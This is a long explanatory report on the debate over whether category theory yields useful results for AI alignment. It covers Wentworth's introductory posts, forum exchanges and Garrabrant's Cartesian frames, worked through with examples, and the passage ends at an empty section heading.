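# Does category theory pay off in AI alignment? The sceptical case on LessWrong and the replies

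## What category theory is and what its critics in alignment say

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes things by the arrows between them and how those arrows combine. It began in pure mathematics, where sets, groups and spaces have constructions of the same form, and a single proof can cover them all. Category theorists have since applied it to databases, networks, probability and artificial agents.

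Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, hope to use category theory to say precisely what an agent is, how a simple model relates to a detailed one, or what a safety guarantee covers. Others, writing mostly on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, object that it has given them definitions and notation but few results. Many of these critics are ambivalent, and some use the mathematics themselves.

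### The definitions, in a pot of water

A category consists of objects and arrows, also called morphisms, between them. When one arrow ends at the object where another starts, the two compose into a single arrow. The grouping makes no difference when three or more arrows compose in a chain. Every object also has an identity arrow, which changes nothing when it composes with another arrow. None of this refers to what is inside an object. Chimes's LessWrong wiki entry *Category theory* counts that as the subject's strength and compares it to a program's interface: a user knows what goes in, what comes out and how programs chain together, without seeing the code.

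John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, used a pot of water to illustrate the main ideas of category theory in a 2020 introduction for LessWrong readers. Each object is a possible state of the water, specified down to the position and momentum of every molecule. The arrows are things one can do to the water, such as heating, salting, stirring or waiting. Heating and then stirring is a composite arrow. Nobody can compute with states this detailed, so an engineer would prefer a second category, in which a state includes only the average velocity, temperature and chemical composition of the water in each of many small cells.

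A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to the objects and arrows of another, preserving composition and identities. The step from molecules to cells, which physicists call coarse-graining, ought to be a functor, because heating and then stirring the molecules should correspond to heating and then stirring the fluid. If Q is the functor, f is heating and g is stirring, then Q(g ∘ f) = Q(g) ∘ Q(f), where g ∘ f means "first f, then g".

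For a single operation, the requirement can be drawn as a square. Here x is a molecular state, s is stirring the molecules, S is stirring in the fluid model, and c is coarse-graining.

```
    x   ---- s ---->   s(x)
    |                   |
    c                   c
    v                   v
   c(x) ---- S ---->  S(c(x)) = c(s(x))
```

The diagram commutes if both routes from the top left corner to the bottom right give the same result for every x, that is, if c(s(x)) = S(c(x)).

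Given functors F and G from a category A to a category B, a natural transformation from F to G supplies an arrow α_X from F(X) to G(X) for each object X of A, such that every resulting square commutes, meaning that α_Y ∘ F(f) = G(f) ∘ α_X for every arrow f from X to Y. In the water example, A has one object, the pot, and one arrow for each recipe of heating, salting and stirring. F maps the pot to the set of its molecular states and each recipe to a rule for changing them. G does the same with fluid states, and c is the natural transformation. Wentworth draws a separate object for each state, but the condition is the same. It is enough to check the basic operations one at a time, because two commuting squares set side by side form a commuting rectangle.

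For example, suppose the pot holds four equal parcels of water, at 10 and 30 degrees in the left half and 40 and 80 degrees in the right. The fluid model records only the average of each half, 20 and 60. Stirring swaps a quarter of the water in each left parcel with its partner on the right. The left parcels end at 17.5 and 42.5 degrees and the right ones at 32.5 and 67.5, so the averages are 30 and 50. Mixing the two original averages in the same proportion gives the same result, since three quarters of 20 plus a quarter of 60 is 30, and three quarters of 60 plus a quarter of 20 is 50. The square therefore commutes, as it would for any four starting temperatures.

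Now suppose stirring swaps the second parcel on the left with the first on the right. The averages become 25 and 55. But a pot that starts with 20 and 20 on the left and 60 and 60 on the right is the same state in the fluid model, and swapping its parcels gives averages of 40 and 40. No rule S can produce both answers from the same input. The best compromise for these two pots, 32.5 and 47.5, is wrong by 7.5 degrees in each half. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) measures such failures by the largest distance between the results of the two routes over the states that matter.

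Baez and Courser (2017), in *Coarse-Graining Open Markov Processes*, prove that a random process with finitely many states has a coarse-grained rule exactly when any two merged states have the same total rate of flow into each merged group. In their example, a process moves from state a to b₁ or b₂ and then to c. Both b₁ and b₂ lead to c at rate 6, so they can be merged, even though b₁ also leads to b₂ at rate 4. They could not be merged if one of them led to c at rate 5 instead.

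A commuting square does not by itself make a good model. Liu and Zhang point out that collapsing every microscopic state into a single macroscopic one also passes consistency tests. For example, a model of the pot whose only state is "there is water" commutes with every kind of stirring but predicts nothing of interest.

### Why it looked relevant to alignment

An agent is smaller than the world it acts in, so it cannot hold a complete model of that world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys the problems that arise when theorists treat the agent as part of its environment, and this is one of the central ones. The agent must appear in its own model. It also needs high-level models, of objects such as tables and chairs, and some account of how these relate to lower-level models. Demski and Garrabrant judged that standard probabilistic reasoning does not give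 a very good account of that relation.

Wentworth went further in *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* and claimed that most of these problems reduce to the problem of abstraction, which is how to throw information away and still predict what one cares about. He also raised a safety question: if an agent states its goals in terms of an old model and then adopts a better one, can it translate the goals safely? Suppose an agent wants the water at 60 degrees and then learns about molecules. The map c can translate its goal, which now covers every molecular state that c sends to a fluid at 60 degrees. If no such map exists, it is unclear what the goal means. Erik Jenner's alignment post *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras* used the commuting square as a candidate definition of a good abstraction and applied it to rounded arithmetic, image classification and agents that choose actions.

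The exact square is an idealisation, though. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth calls exact abstractions an unusual corner case, found in pure mathematics and computer science. Even a chip, which treats both 0.01 and 0.02 volts as a logical zero, occasionally gives a wrong result because of noise.

A large part of applied category theory concerns how the parts of a system fit together. Baez and Courser study processes with inputs and outputs that can be joined end to end, and show that coarse-graining the pieces and then joining them gives a coarse-graining of the whole. Checking a complicated machine piece by piece requires a result of that form. John Baez made a related argument in *safeguarded ai meeting* (2025), that software built on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and yet easier to verify formally. That hope lies behind the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, which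 grew out of David "davidad" Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture. Replying to Moby-Dick (2026) in the online thread *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, Baez put the programme's budget at £59 million and wrote that it involved most people working on both AI safety and category theory. But in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* he reports that all but a few of the teams of category theorists have lost their place in the main project.

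The two communities had met well before that, in May 2021, when the Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory, held a three-week online summit with alignment researchers. According to the opening talk, *Cultivating Strategies* (Spivak, 2021), the Long-Term Future Fund supported the summit with a $50,000 grant. The summit's web page, *Finding the Right Abstractions* (Topos Institute, 2021), describes a "hammer and nail situation" in which category theorists had tools for building abstractions and many people in AI safety felt the lack of good ones.

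Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* describes a meeting between AI safety researchers and category theorists. The safety researchers included people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and the category theorists came from Topos and several universities. The safety researchers asked how to control the existential risk from AI, how people can keep their present control over their environment, and what an abstraction or a model is. The category theorists asked what control is, what a problem is, and what a thing is.

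In *Compositional Active Inference*, one of the talks, Smithe (2021) asked how models "relate, or plug together" and what structure an agent's internal model has. The conversations between talks went less smoothly. When a safety researcher spoke of controlling AI, a category theorist might ask whether the thermostat controls the room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Hirsh, a category theorist who admitted to siding with the category theorists, still found this "a bit frustrating" for the safety researchers. In most conversations Hirsh witnessed, nobody explicitly moved from questioning the concepts to offering tools. Hirsh suggested a second summit, *Testing the Right Abstractions*, to find out whether any of the abstractions were good for the job.

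### The complaint, in four claims

Critics rarely separate their objections, and some can be right while others are wrong. This report divides them into four claims below, though no critic has listed them this way.

The mildest criticism is that the formalism restates what people already knew. Jenner concedes that the idea of abstraction as a commuting square is "very, very far from new", traces the version with categories to computer science, and asks whether the post needed category theory, since every example in it uses ordinary sets and functions. Jenner did not think this decisive. Baez and Courser likewise note that their condition for merging states has a long history. Their addition is about joining pieces, so the criticism applies only to part of their paper.

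A more serious criticism is that category theorists define things and then prove nothing about them. Wentworth, who expects the field to matter, has made this complaint about its applications so far. A reader of Jenner's post thought the relevant diagrams were worth keeping in mind but doubted that they would yield "anything actionable". In a discussion that Pierre R (2025) began with *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?*, James Deikun argued that hardly any theory of any kind applies to the AI systems people actually use. If so, the lack of important categorical results is weak evidence against category theory in particular, though it doesn't support the field either.

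The work is also hard to read without training in category theory. To treat coarse-graining and joining together, Baez and Courser need a "double category", which has objects, two kinds of arrow, and squares that compose in two directions. The full definitions are so long that they refer the reader elsewhere for them. An alignment researcher without the training cannot tell whether such a paper contains an insight or a mistake. This is a serious problem in safety work, because a guarantee is worth little to people who cannot check it.

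The last claim is that effort goes into foundations before a small example works. The summit offers some support. Spivak told the audience that the talk's title still lacked a mathematical meaning. Smithe went from the geometry of spaces to a speculative account of an agent's inner world, and briefly sketched a temperature-regulating system near the end. Hirsh gives the opposing case. Set theorists escaped Russell's paradox by dropping the assumption that any description defines a set and specifying which constructions they would permit. It isn't obvious that work on small examples would have led them there. But they had a contradiction to remove, and they could tell when it was gone. Someone looking for the right definition of "agent" has no such signal, which makes a small test case more valuable.

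### What would count as a payoff

Participants in the debate also confuse different standards of success. This report therefore uses its own division of payoffs into three kinds: a new theorem, an exposed error, and a tool that people use.

A new theorem is evidence for category theory's usefulness only if it does more than use the vocabulary. Pierre R, a master's student, passed on a strict test from a professor of category theory, who asked whether any result about neural networks or algorithms depends on a categorical theorem, or would at least be much harder without one. Ryan Wisnesky replied that people rarely have to use category theory even where it applies, because clever people find ways to do without it. Database theorists, for example, studied how their query languages compose without thinking of it as category theory. A fairer test is whether category theory led someone to a result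 that others wanted and did not have.

Exposing an error is a smaller achievement and easier to recognise. In the example of the pot with the swapped parcels, writing down the square and trying to fill in S shows that the averages leave out something the next step depends on. A modeller who had only fitted a rule to a few pots might have missed it. For this to count in alignment, the error should be one that somebody had made or was about to make.

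In the thread that Pierre R started, Baez emphasised tools most. He argued that applied category theory is often useful less for its theorems than for its software, and that the theorems "merely show that the software makes sense". People could also use such software without learning the difficult mathematics behind it. One candidate is CatColab, a program for building models, which Topos demonstrated at the gathering that Baez describes in *safeguarded ai meeting*. A demonstration shows that the software runs, but its usefulness depends on whether people outside the field choose it for work they already had to do.

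## The debate under John Wentworth's 2020 introduction

Wentworth had given up on category theory a couple of times before he wrote *Category Theory Without The Baggage*. Capable people kept telling him that it was powerful, in ways that sounded close to his own research, so he tried again and wrote up what he learned for readers in the same position. He blamed the textbooks for much of the difficulty, and thought bad definitions limit the adoption of category theory even where equivalent, more intuitive ones exist. His main example was the word "morphism", which he replaced with "path".

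### Categories as paths in graphs

Wentworth starts from a directed graph, which is a set of points with edges that lead from one to another. A path is a chain of edges, and every point also has a path that stays at that point. To turn the graph into a category, he adds a rule for when two paths count as equivalent. The rule must respect composition, so if p is equivalent to q, and x to y, then p followed by x must be equivalent to q followed by y.

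In one of Wentworth's examples, the points are airports, the edges are flights with prices, and two routes are equivalent if they have the same start, end and total price. If New York to Los Angeles costs $300 through either Atlanta or Las Vegas, the two routes remain equivalent when a traveller adds a $150 flight to Honolulu, since both totals rise to $450. A rule that compared prices rounded to the nearest hundred dollars would not always preserve equivalence. Routes at $260 and $340 both round to $300, but with the extra flight they cost $410 and $490, which round to $400 and $500.

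Wentworth explains functors as pattern matching, like searching a text for a word. The query is a small category, and each match inside a larger category is a functor. In the airport example, a query shaped like a commuting square finds pairs of routes that have the same endpoints and total price but may have different stopovers. He then uses the pot of water to illustrate natural transformations.

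Wentworth corrected the post after a commenter, Eigil, pointed out a mistake. Wentworth had treated a query with two equivalent edges between the same two points as having two things to match. Category theorists count equivalent paths as one arrow, so the query matches only one. A commuting square is more informative, because its sides can differ even though the two routes around it are the same arrow. Wentworth conceded that his picture gives the wrong intuition here, but he kept it because it lets him recognise possible categories at a glance, such as chains of web links or friends of friends.

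### Wentworth's doubts and his hope

One reader asked what category theory would add to graph theory for problems like these. Wentworth replied that he had yet to see a really compelling answer. He wrote that category theory has a great many definitions but does not seem to do much with them. He had just finished a set of lectures on applied category theory, where most "applications" showed that something can be formalised in categorical language and then did little with the result. He added that until somebody does more with these formulations, it is unclear whether they are even the right ones.

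In the same thread he predicted that applied category theory would become its own field in the not-so-distant future. He expected its practical uses to look quite different from those of the time, which centred on sets and functions, and described his post as an experiment that throws out most of the subject's existing value to make room for these new uses. He also said he was new to the subject and still hopeful about it. His complaint was about the state of the field in 2020, which he wanted to help change.

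The commenter who put the problem most bluntly was defending the traditional approach. As far as they knew, category theory is only ever used after the fact, to give a structured perspective on things people already understand, and is rarely a means to an end. Even monads, which Haskell programmers use to organise effects such as input and output, came from people already committed to a categorical solution. Wentworth agreed that this was true at present. The commenter thought he was asking the subject for something it does not provide, but Wentworth thought it could provide it.

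A sceptic commenting on another LessWrong introduction, whose author had proposed treating birds as objects and their actions as morphisms, questioned whether this would help to model a flock. One bird may follow another or keep away from it, and such relations do compose, but "follows a bird that keeps away from a third" is not obviously a useful notion. The sceptic expected more from the flock's density, its centre of mass and the velocities of the birds, and added that one could always build a category around a good model later, but the insight would have come from the model.

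### The replies

An algebraic geometer objected to the phrase "bad definitions", arguing that the usual presentation is perfectly suited to organising groups, rings and spaces, and that new presentations should complement it. That is fair, but Wentworth had already granted that the standard view benefits present-day users. The comment started an argument about whether mathematicians ever improve their presentations. One participant doubted it, because getting a whole community to switch is hard. Another replied that fields near abstract algebra do switch when a new formalism is powerful enough, as algebraic geometers did with schemes, a very general replacement for curves and surfaces. In AI, by contrast, the same commenter said that more computing power or a well-chosen subproblem often does as well as the best formalism. If so, the success of categories in algebra is weak evidence that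 they will succeed in alignment.

The commenter who said that uses come after the fact also felt that the path version had thrown away every useful part of the subject. One worry was about isomorphism, the categorical notion of sameness. Take a pair of items with no ranking and a pair in which one item ranks above the other. Mapping the unranked pair onto the ranked pair preserves order, since there was no order to violate, but the reverse mapping does not. So the two pairs are not isomorphic, although each has two members. Wentworth's path version can express this by defining an isomorphism as a path with a return path, where a round trip from either end is equivalent to staying put. Any category can be written as a graph with equivalent paths by making every arrow an edge. The path version is less convenient, however, and a commenter who liked it agreed that the standard definitions usually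 make proofs easier.

It may also be closer to practice. Another commenter noted that David Spivak had described database schemas in much the same way. For example, a company's schema might require every employee to be in the same department as their manager. The path from employee to manager to department is then equivalent to the path straight from employee to department. A functor between two schemas gives a systematic way to move data from one to the other.

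A commenter explained that graph theory and category theory answer different questions. Graph theory covers finding the shortest route or counting the routes, while category theory is about how paths relate to other paths once equivalent ones have been merged. In the airport example, a category that merges the two $300 routes can no longer count them. This clears up a confusion, but the commenter explicitly declined to argue that category theory is useful. A participant with a dissertation in graph theory said that proofs about graphs tend to depend on insights the formal theory does not capture, and saw an advantage in category theory because it brings more of that reasoning into the formalism.

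In the most promising defence, which was one sentence long, a commenter reported getting "great mileage" out of noticing when a wild idea could not be put in categorical form, and treated this as a sign of an error. The comment gave no example, but Wentworth's second post contains one. He considers the different orders in which a processor could carry out a calculation, treating each order as a path between states of the computation. He suggests calling two paths equivalent if they use the same amount of computing resources, and adds that this could get interesting on a processor where two multiplications in a row use a lot of them.

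Suppose an addition takes 1 unit of time and a multiplication takes 2, plus 3 extra if it comes straight after another multiplication. Adding and then multiplying takes 3 units, and so does multiplying and then adding. If the two operations are independent, both orders also end in the same state, so the two paths are equivalent. But if another multiplication follows, the first path takes 8 units in total and the second takes 5. Equivalent paths are no longer equivalent after the same next step, which breaks the rule in Wentworth's first post. Including the latest operation in the description of the state fixes this. As in the pot with the swapped parcels, the summary had left out something that the next step depends on.

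So the check can catch a real mistake, though this one is a slip in an aside, and a compiler writer could have found it without category theory. The check also raises false alarms, because most useful simplifications of physical systems commute only approximately and so fail the exact test.

### The request for examples

Wentworth asked for "meaty examples" and said that his questions were not rhetorical. The commenter who proposed the error check had listed some insights: that the meaning of "invertible" depends on the context, that the maps into and out of an object encode its properties, and that certain constructions recur throughout mathematics. Wentworth replied that these were only definitions. He wanted a case where noticing a special kind of inverse let someone prove something they would not have proved otherwise.

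The commenter's example was linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, which are central to quantum mechanics. Such an operator may have no inverse, or its inverse may not be a legitimate morphism because it is not continuous. The example needs correcting, because in the complete spaces that physicists normally use, a continuous linear operator that is one-to-one and reaches the whole space always has a continuous inverse. The inverse can fail to be continuous only when the operator misses part of the space. Consider the operator that multiplies by x, acting on functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose squares have finite area under the curve. Undoing it means dividing by x, but the square of 1/x has infinite area under the curve, so the operator never produces the constant function 1. The inverse exists only on the functions that the operator does produce, and it is not continuous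 there.

The repaired distinction matters a great deal in analysis, but David Hilbert and others were studying it decades before Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced categories in 1945. It therefore fits Wentworth's complaint that category theory neatly describes ideas that were already known.

He was equally unimpressed by universal constructions, which pick out an object by its relation to all the others. In his own category of whole numbers, an arrow runs from one number to another if the first is divisible by the second. The "product" of 4 and 6 is the number that has arrows to both and receives an arrow from every other number that does. That number is 12, the least common multiple. Seeing this is pleasant but reveals nothing new about 4 and 6. Wentworth said he had yet to see a general theorem about universal constructions, beyond the fact that they are unique up to isomorphism.

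Baez cited one such theorem in the online thread *Category theory is just a language* (Nicodemus, 2023): every functor preserves split coequalizers. Roughly, a split coequalizer merges things into groups and chooses a representative of each group. Its definition consists entirely of equations between composite arrows. Functors preserve composites, so they also preserve these equations. Baez argued that without category theory one cannot even conceive of this result in its full generality. Matteo Capucci, another category theorist, agreed but said he had been talking about applications.

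The commenter who offered the linear operators also argued that category theory can help indirectly. In this view, it does not help someone who sees a house on fire, but it might help a student learn group theory, which helps with renormalisation theory, which describes a gas out of equilibrium. This is plausible as a point about education, but a student can learn the physics by a shorter route, and an alignment researcher who needs the physics has little reason to start with category theory.

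Much later, a reader of the thread recommended *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) as motivation. Baez writes that applied category theorists are "flocking to AI, because that's where the money is", and that he avoids working on AI himself. Funding and jobs show that people are interested, but Wentworth had asked for a result.

### The missing post on the Yoneda lemma

Wentworth planned to write a third post, on the Yoneda lemma, if he came to understand it well enough. He later told a reader that he had not got around to it, and the same reader asked again in late 2025.

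The lemma bears on one of his doubts, whether the arrows into and out of an object can describe everything he cares about in a real system such as a pot of water. It implies that the arrows into an object, together with how they compose, determine the object up to isomorphism. *Intuitive introduction to Abstract Nonsense*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, approaches this idea through a game in which the player sees sets and functions only as unlabelled points and arrows, and has to work out which point is which set. (The post recommends Wentworth's introduction to people who want to do something useful with categories, and is itself written for those curious about the "useless manifestations".) The player can identify one-element sets because each receives exactly one arrow from every set. Any other set has as many elements as there are arrows to it from a one-element set. The player can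 discover that a set has two elements, but not whether they are 1 and 2 or 3 and 4.

The same holds for the water. In a category of bare sets and functions, a hot pot and a cold pot with equally many possible states look identical. A modeller who wants temperature to matter has to build it in, for instance by allowing only maps that respect a temperature scale. The arrows therefore suffice only for properties that the modeller has already put into them. Wentworth cannot use the lemma to choose which arrows to include, and that choice is most of the problem for an alignment researcher.

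According to the 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth worked mainly on natural latents in 2023 and 2024 before shifting focus again. A natural latent is a variable that captures what the parts of a system have in common. Once its value is known, the parts carry no further information about one another, and one can work out the value from different parts separately. The theory is stated in terms of probability, although a participant in a March 2026 discussion among category theorists reported that their tools were increasingly being used in this area too. Wentworth's move to natural latents does not show whether he still holds the doubts he had in 2020.

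### Is it "just a language"?

Category theorists have the same argument among themselves. Nicodemus began the 2023 thread by asking how to decide whether a categorical reformulation is valuable. Taking the sceptic's part, Capucci proposed that a better language must let people say things that are both new and interesting to speakers of the old language. He admitted that little applied work, his own included, squarely meets both conditions. More often, he said, the result is new but solves a problem that is unfashionable in the other field. Wentworth had said something similar, though Capucci puts some of the blame on the fashions of other fields.

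Morgan Rogers agreed that anyone hoping to persuade a sceptic must meet both conditions. Rogers explained that so few do because preparing a categorical approach to a new area takes more than a doctorate's worth of work, and the project may stall if the student has no convincing demonstration by the end.

Baez's best example was epidemiology software. Suppose one model has susceptible, infected and recovered people, and another divides the population into young and old. A construction called a pullback combines the two by pairing up the parts that have matching types. The result has six groups of people, two kinds of recovery, and four kinds of infection, since people of either age can infect people of either age. A modeller could write this out by hand for one disease, but the software performs the same operation on many kinds of model. Baez said the software would have been hard to conceive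 of without category theory, though he acknowledged that the team had not yet fully used that generality. It still comes closer to what Wentworth wanted than anything in his own thread, because the team used the definitions to build something.

Other defences rest on experience. In *A complexity-taming thing*, Capucci (2023) shares an essay on the purpose of applied category theory that he admired enough to want to quote in full. A commenter there quotes Owen Lynch's view that looking at a field through category theory nearly always reveals "some unexploited simplicity". In the thread on language, a participant quoted the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who said that when people ask what new mathematics lets them prove that they couldn't prove before, it is probably important. Rota's examples include famous successes such as random variables and schemes, but people presumably asked the same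 question about many formalisms that are now forgotten.

### Translation between fields

In a 2022 LessWrong thread, two participants discussed why there is no mathematics of roles and goals comparable to mechanics. One suspected a historical accident, since goals did not seem to require much more than calculus. The other thought that the necessary tools, including category theory, had needed a long time to mature. Both saw promise in work by Baez and colleagues on "black-boxing", which hides the inside of a system and keeps only the relation between its inputs and outputs. They agreed that practical benefits were still far off, and the participant who favoured category theory called for a more directed search for mathematics suited to agents.

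A post from March 2026 argues instead that categories can connect fields without reducing one to another. Explaining markets entirely through individual decisions, for example, loses the properties that made markets interesting. The author would rather find the structure that two fields share, and hopes eventually to connect research on agents, biology, governance and cooperation. The author also warns against generalising without a specific problem to solve, and suspects that outsiders see this as category theory's mistake.

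The post borrows the diagrams and ideas without most of the rigour, leaving the results to be checked later by simulation or with an expert. Its main example is that definitions of agents in biology and in AI alignment both fit within cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. The author rates this claim at the "trust me bro" level. Without the rigour, the claim is an analogy, whereas a functor would require, for instance, that connecting two biological control loops corresponds to connecting their engineering counterparts, which might not hold. A commenter added that the areas of mathematics that others have connected this way were much more mature than biology or the theory of agents, so the author might have to rebuild some of the concepts first.

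*The mythology of category theory*, a May 2026 post on John D. Cook's blog, quotes Qiaochu Yuan, who calls category theory "straightforwardly useful stuff for some purposes in some fields" and credits it with simplifying some proofs. Yuan considers the "mythology" around it mostly wishful thinking and projection. The post explains this mythology as the belief that category theory can deliver specific outputs without specific inputs. One reader, a self-described "recovering" dilettante, had kept looking for results as good as the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. The reader had found descriptions of patterns instead, but thought that these might still lead to new techniques.

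## Cartesian frames: a theory of agency that uses categories

In late 2020 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a theory of agency written largely in the language of categories. It contains a good number of theorems, which makes it a useful test of the complaint that category theory adds only notation. The theory starts from the problem that no sharp line separates a real agent from its environment. A Cartesian frame represents one way of drawing the line. In a football match, the agent could be a whole team in one frame and a single player in another, with the player's teammates as part of the environment.

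### The umbrella table

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function that gives a world a · e for each a in A and e in E. A finite frame is a table with a row for each a and a column for each e. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), a talk that introduced the theory, uses the example of an agent who may carry an umbrella (u) or not (n) in rain (r) or sun (s), so W has four worlds: ur, us, nr and ns.

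| Agent's policy | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | ur | us |
| Never carry | nr | ns |
| Carry only if it rains | ur | ns |
| Carry only if it is sunny | nr | us |

A property of the world is a set S of worlds, so "it is raining" is the set {ur, nr}. The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S, and can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside it. It controls S if it can do both. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because the first row lies inside {ur, us} and the second lies outside. It also controls whether its umbrella suits the weather, using the third and fourth rows. It does not control the rain, since every row contains one rainy world and one sunny one.

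The agent observes S if it can make its behaviour depend on S in any way it likes. More exactly, for any two policies a₀ and a₁, it must have a policy that gives the same world as a₀ whenever the resulting world is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever it is outside S. The agent in the table observes the rain. For example, it can use the third row to combine "always carry" in the rain with "never carry" in the sun. Without the last two rows, it would still control the umbrella but would no longer observe the rain.

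The definitions give strange answers in some cases. Suppose the frame has a third column for a meteor that strikes before the agent is born, with the same world m in every row. The agent now controls nothing, because it cannot ensure any property that excludes m or prevent any property that includes it. Yet it "observes" the meteor, because all its policies lead to the same world in that column, so any of them meets the definition there. To deal with the lost control, Garrabrant defines an operation that deletes columns, which lets one ask what the agent controls assuming no meteor strikes.

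### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

If the environment has at least one option, no property is both controllable and observable. Garrabrant called this the first interesting result of the theory.

Suppose the agent both controls and observes S, and let e be any option of the environment. Because the agent controls S, it has a policy a₁ that always leads into S and a policy a₀ that never does. Because it observes S, it also has a policy a that matches a₀ when the result is in S and matches a₁ when the result is outside S. If a · e is in S, then a · e equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, then a · e equals a₁ · e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictions, so the agent cannot both control and observe S.

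An agent that both observed and controlled whether it was carrying an umbrella would need a policy of carrying one exactly when it was not carrying one. The theorem needs the condition on the environment because a table with rows but no columns satisfies every definition vacuously.

The proof uses only rows and columns, with no morphisms, but the result is still good. In the theory, the environment must have all the control over whatever the agent observes, an idea that Rohin Shah found new and valuable when he summarised the theory in the Alignment Newsletter. Garrabrant also saw a hint of time in it, since the facts an agent observes must in some sense come before the facts it controls. In chess, White's second move can depend on Black's first, but White's first move cannot. Black's first move is therefore not observable in a frame where White chooses a policy for the whole game. It becomes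 observable once White's first move is treated as part of the environment. As the game goes on, White controls less and observes more.

### What morphisms add

A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F. It lets C's agent play D's game. The function g turns the agent's options into options in D, and h turns the moves of D's environment into moves in C. The equation is another commuting square, which requires that translating the agent's option into D gives the same world as translating the environment's move into C.

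There is a morphism from the two-row umbrella table to the four-row one, and it leaves everything as it is. There is none in the other direction, because the smaller table has no row to match "carry only if it rains". So a morphism from C to D indicates that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

Mathematicians already knew Cartesian frames as Chu spaces. Garrabrant renamed them because interpreting them in terms of agency raises different questions. The older theory already had operations such as swapping the agent with the environment or combining two agents into a team.

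Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, restated the basic definitions with morphisms. An agent can ensure S exactly when there is a morphism to its frame from a table with a single row that lists the members of S. Composing morphisms then shows that if there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D, D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can. But it is just as short to prove this directly: if every world in row a of C is in S, then so is every world in row g(a) of D, because each has the form a · h(f) and therefore appears in row a.

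The new definition of observation is more illuminating, because it shows that an agent that observes whether it rains can be split into one agent for rainy days and another for sunny days. This is not obvious from the original definition. Suppose one table covers rainy days and another covers sunny days, each with the options of carrying an umbrella or not. Their categorical product is a frame in which the agent chooses an option for each table and the environment chooses which table applies. That gives four policies and two kinds of weather, as in the table above. The same construction turns 4 and 6 into 12 in Wentworth's category of whole numbers. In general, an agent observes S exactly when its frame is equivalent to the product of a frame with all its worlds in S and a frame with all its worlds outside S. Two frames are equivalent if their tables match, up to labels, after we merge identical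 rows and identical columns.

Garrabrant used this definition to prove the incompatibility theorem again, in what he called a slightly stronger version. This version adds only the case of the table with no rows and no columns.

Using morphisms did not prevent mistakes either. The post originally claimed that when an agent can choose between two games, it controls exactly what it would control in one game or the other, and the proof given was "trivial". Ramana Kumar replied with a counterexample that used two small tables. In one game the agent can guarantee the outcome x but cannot rule it out, and in the other it can rule x out but cannot guarantee it. The agent controls x in neither game, but it does control x if it can choose which game to play. Garrabrant thanked Kumar and deleted the claim.

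### Two definitions of a subagent

The definition of a subagent relies most heavily on category theory. It uses a special frame, ⊥, whose agent chooses a world, so its table is a single column listing all of W. A morphism from C to ⊥ is equivalent to a choice of one column of C, because h picks the column and g must then send each row to the world where that row meets the column. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D, meaning it equals a morphism from C to D followed by a morphism from D to ⊥.

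Suppose Alice and Bob go out together, and the pair has an umbrella if either of them brings one. The pair's frame D consists of the first two rows of the umbrella table. Alice's frame C treats Bob as part of her environment.

| Alice | Bob brings one, rain | Bob brings one, sun | Bob does not, rain | Bob does not, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings one | ur | us | ur | us |
| Does not | ur | us | nr | ns |

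There are exactly two morphisms from C to D, one for each of Bob's choices. If Bob brings no umbrella, Alice's choice decides whether the pair carries one, but if he brings one, both of her options lead to "always carry". Together the two morphisms account for all four columns of Alice's table, so Alice is a subagent of the pair, meaning that she affects the world only through the pair.

Under the other definition, which uses no morphisms, C is a subagent of D if C's agent is playing a game whose outcomes are the options of D's agent, and playing this game followed by D is equivalent to C. In the example, the game is a two-by-two table of Alice's choices against Bob's, with "always carry" in three cells and "never carry" in the fourth. Combining this game with the weather gives Alice's table. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) gives both definitions and proves them equivalent.

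With the categorical definition, one can prove in a few lines that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent. If C₀ is a subagent of C₁ and C₁ is a subagent of C₂, then any morphism from C₀ to ⊥ passes through C₁, and the part from C₁ to ⊥ passes through C₂, so the whole morphism passes through C₂. Proving this with the game definition requires putting one game inside another and keeping track of which frames are merely equivalent. But the game definition makes it easier to see what a subagent is and to construct one, and it gives a quicker proof that equivalent frames are subagents of each other.

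Garrabrant wanted "subagent" to describe both a member's relation to a team and an agent's relation to its former self after it has made a commitment. For example, if the agent in the four-row table gives up the two policies that depend on the weather, it becomes a subagent of its former self. He argued that the two relations are fundamentally one concept, partly because the categorical definition is simple.

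A commenter with long experience of category theory noted that the field's standard notion of a subobject is stricter than Garrabrant's definition. It requires different options of C to go to different options of D, and every column of C to come from a column of D. The agent that makes a commitment meets these requirements, but Alice does not, because her frame has four columns and the pair's has only two. Garrabrant therefore could not use the standard concept, and his definition is more than a translation of it.

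It also allows two agents to be subagents of each other even though their frames are not equivalent. Suppose Alice can choose cake, choose pie, or leave the decision to Bob. She is a subagent of the pair, which can choose cake or pie. But if she commits herself not to delegate, she has the same two options, so the pair is equivalent to this later, more limited Alice and is therefore a subagent of the original Alice. Garrabrant found this surprising and had no simple description of when it happens. One could also take it as a sign that the two relations should have stayed separate.

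### Armstrong's translation

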